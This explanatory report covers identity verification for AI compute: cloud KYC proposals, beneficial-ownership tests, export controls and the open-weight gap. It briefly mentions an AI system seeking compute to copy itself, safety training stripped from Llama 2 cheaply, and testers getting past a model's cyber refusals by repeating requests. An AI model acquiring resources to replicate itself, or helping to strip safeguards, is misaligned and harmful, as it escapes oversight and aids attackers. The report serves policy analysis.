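# Identity Verification in the AI Compute Stack: Clouds, Resellers, GPU Clusters and APIs

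## The AI compute supply chain and what identity verification means

Identity verification in the AI compute stack means that suppliers check who their customers are, and sometimes who owns them and what they are doing, before or while providing them with AI chips or access to AI models. Banks first developed the practice, known as know-your-customer (KYC), to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. In AI, it mostly applies to computing power, or "compute", meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models, along with the buildings, networks and software that support them. Few users own these chips, so they rent them or send requests to a model that runs on someone else's.

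### From the chip to the user

Suppose a lawyer types a question into a contract-review application. The application forwards the text to an API provider, a company that runs a model and returns its answers to other software without handing over the model. The API provider may rent its chips from a cloud provider. The cloud provider bought the chips from a chip seller and may lease the building from a data center owner. The chain may also include a reseller, which buys cloud capacity or API access and sells it on. Each party normally deals only with those next to it in the chain.

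| Party | What it sells | What it normally knows about the next party towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | AI chips and servers | The buyer's name, the delivery address and the use the buyer declares; little after delivery |
| Data center owner | Space, power, cooling and network connections | Which company leases the halls and how much power it draws, but not that company's customers |
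| Cloud provider | Chips by the hour, on which customers run their own software (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) | The account holder, the payment details, the type and number of chips and the hours of use, but not the code or data |
| Reseller | Cloud capacity or API access bought from someone else | Whatever it chooses to ask; the original supplier may see only the reseller |
| API provider | A model's answers, request by request | The developer's account, the payment details and the text of the requests, but usually not who typed them |
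| Application | A finished product, such as the contract-review tool | A login and an email address, perhaps the name of a paying firm |

One company often fills several of these roles. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside supplier to check it, so the paper would extend a supplier's duties to computing power that a company uses internally. Otherwise a large firm could avoid those duties by acting as its own supplier.

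Many proposals depend on the cloud provider's position in the table. The provider already holds billing records, which it needs to get paid, and basic technical data, which it needs to keep the hardware working. It does not need to read the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make doing so technically impossible.

### Training a model and running one

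Customers use AI chips to train models and to run them. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large body of data. A big training run occupies a cluster, which is many computers linked to work on one task. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer requests like the lawyer's. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular service answers so many requests that it also needs a great many chips. A large bill for chip-hours is therefore poor evidence of whether a customer is training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference with data they already hold, though they count evasion among the unsolved problems.

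Training a model and running one involve different customers and suppliers. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that rent chips do so through a cloud account. Almost anyone can run one through an API or an application. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), the best-known early proposal for KYC in this field, covers development but not inference. Heim and colleagues likewise exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. The checks in these two papers would not apply to someone misusing an existing model through an API, and only the API provider could stop them. Open-weight models, however, have parameters that anyone can download. A customer who runs one on rented chips has no API provider, so the cloud provider is the only supplier that can check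 the customer.

### Who the customer is, who owns it, and what it is doing

Verifying a customer involves at least three separate questions, about identity, ownership and use. A supplier can get the identity right while knowing nothing about ownership or use.

Tessaly Imaging, a hypothetical company registered in Singapore, asks a cloud provider for 500 AI chips for three months to train software that reads chest X-rays. It sends a certificate of incorporation, a tax number, an address and a scan of its managing director's passport. Everything is genuine and consistent with the company register. The provider now knows who its customer is.

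A holding company owns all of Tessaly's shares, and a robot maker headquartered in Shenzhen owns all of the holding company's shares. Suppose the cloud provider borrows the test that US banks use to identify beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a customer. A bank must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company, plus one individual who controls it, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules.) The robot maker has thousands of shareholders, and none holds more than a few percent, so the provider finds no owner above the threshold and records the managing director as the person in control. The provider has applied the test correctly, but its file doesn't mention China.

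China would appear only if the provider looked for the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. US policy has used both tests. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers set an ownership threshold of 25 percent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule of November 2026 instead depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A supplier set up to apply one test may not be ready to apply the other.

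Passports and share registers don't show how a customer uses its chips. Tessaly's X-ray project might be real but need only a tenth of them. Tessaly might use the rest to train a language model for its parent, or rent them out by the week to its own customers. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can easily collect a statement of purpose but will often struggle to verify it. The provider might notice that the chips are networked in a way that suits large training runs rather than the small job Tessaly described, but it could not confirm what data went into the training without seeing the data or the code.

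### The banking model, step by step

Banks have procedures for all three questions, and nearly every proposal for AI suppliers borrows from these procedures. The steps are roughly as follows, with the compute version taken from Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements.

1. Collect. The bank takes down identifying details. For each beneficial owner, according to the law firm Troutman (2026), these are a name, an address, a date of birth and a Social Security number or another permitted number. Egan and Heim's list for compute customers is longer: it includes proof of incorporation, directors, board members and the company's articles, and for individuals also aliases, nationality and place of birth.
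2. Verify. The bank compares those details with evidence that does not depend on the customer's word. A compute provider could use government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect little difficulty here, because companies already keep this information ready for their banks.
3. Identify the owners, by the 25 percent and control tests above.
4. Screen. Staff or software compare the names with official lists. Two that matter for compute are the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions. Screening only works on names the supplier has, so a gap in ownership data becomes a gap here.
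5. Monitor. From the stated purpose of the account the bank builds a risk profile, and it then watches for transactions that don't fit. The equivalents for compute include an order that outgrows the declared project, training where the customer had announced inference, and large flows of data to a country of concern.
6. Keep records. A compute provider would file its refusals as well as its approvals, so that investigators could later connect an account to a real company.
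7. Report. Banks send reports of suspicious activity to the government. Compute providers would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government defines.

A customer identification program (CIP) is the written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping identity data. It covers only identity, so a supplier can have a good CIP and still have no procedure for ownership or use. US regulators are still extending the CIP model to new industries. In June 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies proposed a CIP for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

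Ownership data also goes stale, and the US has been loosening its rules on how often banks must refresh it. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened a new account. Mondaq's *FinCEN simplifies CDD requirements for financial institutions* explains that FinCEN now requires this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a new check. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed making this change permanent on 17 November 2026, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number, and confirm that banks may ask about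 immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors justify it.

WilmerHale welcomes the change in frequency because it sees little value in collecting the same facts repeatedly. That seems right for a customer whose ownership is stable. But if Tessaly's founders had sold the company to the robot maker six months after opening their first account, a bank under the new approach would find out only if something prompted it to look. A cloud provider that copied the approach would have the same problem each time Tessaly ordered more chips.

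AI suppliers also have less to check customers' answers against. In 2023, Egan and Heim pointed to a coming requirement for companies registered in the US to tell FinCEN who controls them, which FinCEN had designed in response to shell companies. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration has since eliminated most of that reporting, though banks must still identify owners. An AI supplier therefore could not count on a federal register to check what most American companies say about their owners.

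### The vocabulary of export control

The procedure comes from banking, but much of the legal pressure on AI suppliers comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A license is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. A license exception lets a company proceed without applying for a license if it meets the conditions set in the rules.

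Many of these rules apply only if a supplier has "knowledge" of some fact, which BIS defines to include "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists. BIS infers this awareness when a person consciously disregards or willfully avoids the evidence. So a cloud provider that noticed Tessaly's engineers logging in from Shenzhen and decided not to ask why could not safely claim ignorance. Suppliers therefore have a reason to investigate warning signs even where no rule requires an identity check.

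Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, among others, in the group. The State Department decides which countries are on the list, and its version prevails if the BIS table differs. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, so rules aimed at China often name it separately.

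Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, even though nothing crosses a border. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does not count. BIS's *Deemed exports* exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens. For a person with two foreign nationalities, the one acquired most recently generally governs. An employer or supplier applying this rule needs to know the individual's citizenship or residence status, which no company register contains.

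How ownership counts under these rules is unsettled. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions on certain listed organisations to their affiliates. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the robot maker in Shenzhen were on the Entity List, its listing would not by itself apply to Tessaly during the suspension. Tessaly could still fall under the remote-access rule because of where its parent is headquartered.

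### Company accounts and chatbot users

Most people who have gone through an identity check online did so as individuals, for instance when a chatbot asked them to prove their age. An age check establishes one fact about a person and in principle needs no name, while a fuller identity check ties the account to a named individual. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the examples of uploading an ID document or taking a selfie. It treats checks by AI companies on their users as a separate proposal from checks by cloud providers on AI developers.

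A cloud account or an API organization usually belongs to a company, so the supplier needs to know that the company exists, that the person acting for it exists, and that this person is authorized to represent it. These checks establish who is responsible for the account, but not who uses it. Software sends requests with an API key, a long string that functions as a password, and the key may serve hundreds of employees, every user of an application, or a thief who has copied it. An API provider may have checked the company behind a contract-review tool, including all its shareholders, without knowing that a particular lawyer uses the tool.

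An individual check has the opposite limitation, because it may not reveal who the person works for. If a Tessaly engineer opens a personal chatbot account and proves that she is 34, the chatbot company learns her age but nothing about her employer.

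## Why computing power is treated as a control point

Building an AI model requires data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. A government could try to control any of these, but most proposals target computing power. The fullest argument for that choice is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It rests on four properties of computing power. Large amounts are easy to detect, whoever holds the chips can exclude others from using them, anyone can count chips and look up how fast they run, and very few firms make or own them.

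The paper rates data, algorithms, talent and finished models on the same properties, and only compute scores high on all of them. A finished model scores low on detection and measurement because it is a file, and it can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

### The four properties in 2026

In early 2024 a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips was large. Sastry and colleagues calculated that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. OpenAI's computing capacity, spread over many sites, grew from about 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1,900 at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. That much power would supply roughly 1.5 million American homes, and computing capacity on that scale would be very hard to hide.

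AI data centers are still hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the group's map of large AI data centers covers only a minority of the world's estimated AI computing power. Finding a building also doesn't reveal whose model is running inside it. Sastry and colleagues accept that a government would need the data center's owner to report that, which is one reason to want customer records.

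A company that holds a chip can exclude any user by disconnecting them, and two customers can't use the same computing time. By contrast, people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But a chip seller loses the power to exclude users when it delivers the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite US export controls.

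Cloud providers can also measure their own customers' use of computing power more precisely than outsiders can estimate a company's total, because they bill by the chip-hour. Epoch AI, for example, converts different chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their maximum rated speeds, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. This is a reasonable common unit, though chips with the same rating can perform differently on real work. Even so, the group's range for Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

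Concentration has changed the most. The 2024 paper used figures from 2020 to 2023, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics chips. Nvidia now has more serious competition. Google's own chips total almost 4 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth of the world total, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

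Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had around a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. For identity checks, who owns the chips matters more than who designs them, because four of the five American companies rent computing power to others. A rule that bound only those four would reach a large part of the market.

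### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for a year. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, and the provider had no duty to verify who it was. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would lose American providers business and push Chinese firms towards their own technology. They preferred to let the rentals continue under supervision, and made four recommendations to the US government:

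1. Set a threshold of total computation above which the checks apply. They suggested starting at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, and reviewing the figure regularly. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time.
2. Set clear duties for providers, adapted from the steps that banks follow and including a duty to look for fraud.
3. Create a unit in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry and enforce it. The authors wanted a power to make providers suspend a customer, and suggested rewards for whistleblowers.
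4. Bring in other countries, beginning with those that have many data centers. In the longer term they wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. The US could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, though Egan and Heim hoped to rely on goodwill.

The argument for supervising rentals is that a cloud provider keeps control of the chips it rents out. After an export, the seller can't take the chip back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud customer has only the computing time it is using at the moment, and the provider can see how much that is and limit or end it at any time. A government can therefore allow a customer it has doubts about a little computing power and withdraw permission later.

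Once a customer has finished training a model, it can copy the model to its own machines, and closing the account won't bring the model back. Identity checks for training must therefore happen before or during the run.

Egan and Heim most wanted to catch customers linked to the Chinese military, who might use American chips to build military AI. They also worried about any developer, American or not, whose model might help novices make biological weapons, carry out automated cyberattacks or behave in harmful ways that nobody intended. For these developers, the scheme was mainly an early warning that would let the government learn who was training the largest models and talk to them about the risks. A footnote adds that an AI system might try to obtain computing power to copy itself, which would be harder if providers dealt only with real legal entities.

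Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to make the rules on access and use cloud providers' technical controls to enforce them. They don't want the providers to have the final say, because a company that earns money from each customer has a reason to admit too many.

### What each gate can stop

Cloud providers and other suppliers can turn a customer away. Each controls something different, and a refused customer can get around each in different ways.

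| Gate | What it can stop | What it can reverse later | Where a refused customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | A sale to a particular buyer or destination | Almost nothing after delivery | A middleman, a smuggler or a cloud provider |
| Cloud provider | Training or running any model on its chips, including open-weight models | Access to the chips, but not possession of a model already copied elsewhere | Another provider, perhaps abroad, or its own chips |
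| API provider | Use of its own model, down to a single request | Access to the account, but not answers already given | Another API or an open-weight model |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Publication of the weights | Nothing after publication | Any copy on the internet |

The API provider has the most precise control because it can read the requests, but users can easily get around it. If a provider closes an account because its user keeps asking for working attacks on other people's software, the user can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and rent chips to run it. Only the cloud provider could then refuse to serve the user. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

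The user might not need to set up the model. Epoch AI notes that the large American clouds offer ready-made APIs for open-weight models. When a customer uses one of these, the cloud provider is also the API provider and can apply both kinds of check.

Egan and Heim's scheme would not catch someone who uses a finished model to create cyberattacks, because its suggested threshold corresponds to a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that most compute governance still focuses on developing models. To catch people who misuse finished ones, a cloud provider would have to check small customers too.

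Checking customers' identities would give investigators a name, which might deter some people, but it wouldn't tell the provider what customers were doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could instead look for unusual patterns of computing, such as a customer using AI at great length to find software vulnerabilities. The paper leaves open whether this kind of misuse would need enough computing power to stand out. At $1,000 per attack, it probably wouldn't use enough for a provider to notice.

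Controlling cloud access may also restrict any given level of AI capability only temporarily. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. A user who can wait that long can run such a model without a cloud account.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models were years behind, a ban from the leading APIs would be a serious obstacle. The gap is in fact a matter of months, though estimates vary with the test:

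| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General ability of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cyber ability of two open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
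| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and got similar results. CAISI found that the model's general ability resembled that of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber ability that of one from February 2026.

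The true gap may be somewhat wider. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. This may be because some developers prepare their models, deliberately or not, for the public tests. Raschka also points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

The usual reply to the open-weight objection is that a lead of a few months is still useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This seems right for a browser maker that can ship a fix in days, but the argument is weaker for a hospital with old equipment, or for biological risks, where a defence might take years to develop.

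The gap matters because safeguards on open-weight models are weak. A developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps a little, but users with the weights can often undo that training. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. AISI's testers mostly didn't need to remove DeepSeek V4-Pro's safety training. The model occasionally refused their cyber tasks, and they got past the refusals by asking again.

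Stricter checks at the API can therefore keep a refused customer from using the newest closed models and delay their access to equally capable models by some months. The checks can't prevent that access permanently unless developers stop publishing weights or cloud providers become much better at recognising misuse.

### Cheaper training, private chips and foreign clouds

Training a model to a given level of ability also gets cheaper each year, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed and better chips reduce its price. Any fixed compute threshold will therefore eventually miss models it was meant to catch. Sastry and colleagues reply that reaching the frontier still takes more compute each time, even as last year's abilities become cheap, so the first developers to reach a dangerous ability will probably be large and few. OpenAI's growth so far supports this argument. Its computing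 power grew about seventeenfold in 2024 and 2025, and it has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

So the argument holds for the first developer to reach an ability and gets steadily weaker for those that follow. It would be weaker for everyone if developers learned to spread a large training run over many small data centers, because the run would be harder to find and no single provider would see all of it.

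A further objection is that some of the most important developers don't rent. Epoch AI estimated what five of them used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
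| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its own parent company |

These uncertain figures put OpenAI and Anthropic at a little under half of the total. A duty to check outside customers would miss most of the rest. Anthropic was also planning to buy many of Google's chips in 2026. By contrast, SpaceX has begun renting out some of its capacity.

Governments don't need identity checks to identify the largest chip owners, such as Google. They lack information about what these companies are training, but could ask them directly. Egan and Heim were open to making companies keep records of their own large projects, although they thought the president would probably have to grant new authority for it. A lesser-known company that buys a few thousand chips is a harder case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud records don't cover chips on a company's own premises. The chip seller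 may be the only supplier that deals with such a buyer.

Customers can also go abroad, and Egan and Heim accepted that US providers could lose them to countries with lighter rules if the US acted alone. How much this matters depends on the size of the job. Someone who wants to train a frontier model has few places to go, because all the chips Chinese companies own roughly equal what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. American companies also own many data centers in other countries, and the US has begun to regulate offshore rentals through its remote-access rule of November 2026.

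The high concentration of computing power is a good reason to expect checks to work on large training runs, but not on small-scale misuse. A customer who needs only a few dozen chips could find them in a small unchecked share of the supply. Google has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, about 5 million H100 equivalents, so the total is around 20 million. If 99 percent of it were under strict checks, the remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 H100 equivalents, nearly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

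A larger customer could try to look small by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only a modest order. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information about their customers. Because competitors that share such information may break US antitrust law, Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

Some dangerous models need little compute even to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and it beat human experts at its task. A similar model for designing pathogens could fall well below any threshold aimed at frontier chatbots. Egan and Heim deliberately left such models out because they thought a threshold low enough to include every AI model would burden the whole industry and produce more information than the government could use.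 They proposed handling specialised models through other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known threats.

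## How a cloud provider checks its customers: the US proposal and India's rule

Egan and Heim proposed checking only the customers who train the largest models. Three months later, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers, including those on free trials. That proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), has not become law, but it is still the US government's fullest account of how KYC would work at a cloud provider. India has had a simpler rule in force since 2022.

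### A rule designed for hackers

The US proposal began as a response to hacking. A foreign group that wants to attack an American hospital can rent a server from an American cloud provider, then drop it and rent another before investigators catch up. If the group rented through a foreign reseller that keeps no customer records, investigators with a court order may learn only the reseller's name.

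President Trump responded with Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), which he signed the day before he left office. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign cloud customers and to give itself a way to restrict those tied to hacking. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. This emergency, over cyberattacks from abroad, dates from 2015.

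Part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a general order on AI, extended this scheme. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) placed it under the same emergency. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers run identity checks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own order in place.

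By the time the proposal came out, officials were as concerned about China as about hacking. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named Chinese competition as a particular focus. Yet the identification rules do not ban Chinese customers. Under this proposal alone, a provider could rent a verified Beijing company as many chips as the company wanted. The checks would mainly help investigators learn who was behind an account.

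### Deciding whether the customer is foreign

Suppose Tessaly Imaging, the hypothetical X-ray company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is a robot maker in Shenzhen, applies to an American cloud provider for its 500 chips. The proposal has no minimum size, so it would cover a student's trial server as well as a cluster.

Under Commerce's proposal, an American provider's foreign subsidiaries would not count as American providers. If Tessaly signed its contract with a Singapore subsidiary, the duties might not apply at all, unless the subsidiary resold its parent's service and so counted as a foreign reseller.

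The provider must next decide whether Tessaly and its beneficial owners are "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners qualify, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. Tessaly is a Singapore company, so it is foreign.

But Tessaly could set up a subsidiary in Delaware, which would be a US person. Under the proposal, as under the similar test banks use, a beneficial owner is someone with a 25 percent share or "substantial control". The 25 percent threshold would again miss everyone behind the robot maker. If Tessaly then put a manager living in California in charge of the subsidiary, that manager would also be a US person, regardless of citizenship. The provider could reasonably conclude that nobody foreign was involved. It would identify the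 foreign involvement only if it decided that someone in Shenzhen had substantial control. Commerce had not settled the definition of that term and asked for public comments on it.

A provider can't tell in advance which customers are foreign, so it has to ask them all. Commerce was inconsistent about how much data Americans would have to give. Under the proposal's explanatory section, providers would collect the basic details from all prospective customers, but the text of the rule requires those details only from foreign ones.

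### Collecting and verifying the details

For a foreign company and its foreign beneficial owners, the provider would need at least the following:

| Required data | Details | What the data would show about Tessaly |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Every name under which the business operates | Its name in the Singapore register |
| Address | Main place of business, country of incorporation, and the places where the customer will use the service | The Singapore office, and Shenzhen only if Tessaly declares it |
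| Beneficial owners | Their names, with the same identifying details for each foreign one | Perhaps only the managing director |
| Payment | Card or account number, cryptocurrency wallet or equivalent | A link to the parent, if the parent pays |
| Contact | Email address and telephone number | Very little |
| IP addresses | Each internet address used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time | Log-ins from Shenzhen, unless the engineers hide their location |

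The data in the last row is probably the most useful for finding Tessaly's parent, and it is the only data that keeps accumulating after the account opens. But the proposal doesn't specify how a provider should respond to log-ins from Shenzhen, and a customer can cheaply disguise where they come from.

Commerce left passport and other national identity numbers off the minimum list because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The list also omits nationality, which makes it hard to decide whether an individual is a US person, since a French citizen with a green card may have the same kind of name, email address and credit card as one without. Commerce let providers choose what else to ask for, and invited comments on whether its list was enough to tell foreign customers from US ones.

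Before opening the account, the provider would verify the details to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. It may use documents, other methods or both, provided that its written customer identification program describes them and explains how staff decide whether a document is valid. There is no official list of acceptable documents. One provider might compare Tessaly's certificate of incorporation with the Singapore register and ask for the managing director's passport, while another might only search a commercial database. If the normal checks left doubts about a company, the provider would have to find out more about the people behind it, including those who signed for it.

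Commerce called this approach "risk-based" and meant it to spare small providers from procedures designed for large ones. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a program would need to comply. The objection seems fair, because a company facing penalties wants to know how much checking is enough, and a customer rejected by a careful provider will look for a careless one. But a fixed list of required documents would also cause problems. A freelancer in a country with poor public records may be unable to get documents that any Singapore company can produce.

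After an account opens, providers would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners and periodically recheck the information themselves. This is stricter than what US banks now do, but between rechecks providers would still depend on their customers' honesty.

### When verification fails

Each provider would have to specify in its program when it refuses an account, when it closes one, and how a legitimate customer who has failed a check can resolve the problem. The program would also cover what customers may do during verification, when a provider might restrict their permissions or monitor them more closely.

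This last provision fits badly with the duty to verify customers before opening an account, and Commerce asked whether it should allow any access before verification. Even brief access could be enough for a hacker, who may need a server for only a few hours. Tessaly wants its chips for three months, so several weeks of provisional access could let it finish a good part of a training run.

Commerce set no deadline for resolving these cases, but providers would report to the department how many accounts belonged to unverified foreign customers, when each account began, what they were doing to verify the customer, and when they would close the account if verification failed. They would also explain how they stopped the same people from signing up again.

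### Records, certification and penalties

The provider would keep the identifying details, a copy or description of each document, the results of its checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancies. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Only employees who needed the records could see them. Providers could still share threat information, which might help them recognise a hacker who moves from one to another.

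Tessaly's file would normally stay with the provider, and investigators would have to ask for it. Commerce would receive a description of the program itself. Before serving its first foreign customer, a new provider would certify that it had one, and every provider would renew its certification each year. The form asks for:

- the tools the provider uses to verify foreign customers and to detect hacking;
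- its total number of customers, and a description of its business in foreign countries;
- a list of its foreign resellers;
- the unverified accounts;
- a statement that it has updated the program for new services and new threats.

Commerce could require a provider to hand over a copy of the program within ten days, ask for an audit and tell the provider what to fix. Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried a maximum fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce expected to give providers about a year to comply after a final rule.

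The program covers identity and part of ownership, but includes no general duty to ask what the customer wants the computing power for. The rule also does not explicitly require screening names against government lists, although Commerce assumes in its cost analysis that staff would check lists of known hackers.

### Watching behaviour instead of checking names

A provider could ask the commerce secretary to exempt it from most of these duties by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and showing that it was good at catching abuse. The provider would define red flags for hacking, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a warning from a victim. Staff would look for these and respond, for instance by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve the program.

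The commerce secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding whether to exempt a provider. Helping with investigations and joining an industry group that shared information about abuse while protecting customers' privacy would count in the provider's favour. Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time. Even an exempt provider would have to report foreign customers' large training runs.

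This alternative makes sense for hacking, because a criminal who passes every sign-up check with a stolen identity may still reveal himself by scanning thousands of other people's computers. It would work poorly for a customer like Tessaly, which pays its bills, attacks nobody and trains a language model for its parent. None of the suggested red flags would detect this training, and the exempt provider might not have collected the ownership data either. Some commenters on an earlier notice in 2021 opposed all exemptions, arguing that they defeated the purpose of the order.

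### Barring a country or a person

The proposal's "special measures" would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit cloud accounts or attach conditions to them. The secretary could apply these measures to a foreign country where a significant number of people use American cloud services for hacking or supply them to hackers, or to a particular foreign person with a pattern of doing either.

Commerce could open an investigation on its own initiative or on a tip from another agency or a provider. For a country, it would consider how much hacking comes from there and whether local authorities help American investigators. For a person, it would also weigh how much of the business was legitimate and whether a milder step would do. It would then have to consider the harm to American providers and their lawful customers. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

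These powers are slow for their purpose. Commerce justified the proposal by arguing that hackers quickly abandon servers and rent new ones. According to the explanatory text, a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule itself gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. Six months' notice might be reasonable for cutting off a large reseller with many innocent customers, but a hacking group would have switched servers long before then.

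A measure against China also wouldn't automatically reach Tessaly, which is in Singapore. The provider would have to recognise that the account was really for someone in China. Commerce could impose a measure only on grounds of hacking, not merely because a Chinese company was training a competitive AI model.

### Objections and costs

The 2021 notice drew 21 comments. Many supported record-keeping across a wide range of cloud services, and commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers. Others doubted that verification would work, because experienced hackers know how to get around identity checks. Several warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Many wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, while others wanted to protect companies that sell finished software or development tools without renting out raw computing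 power.

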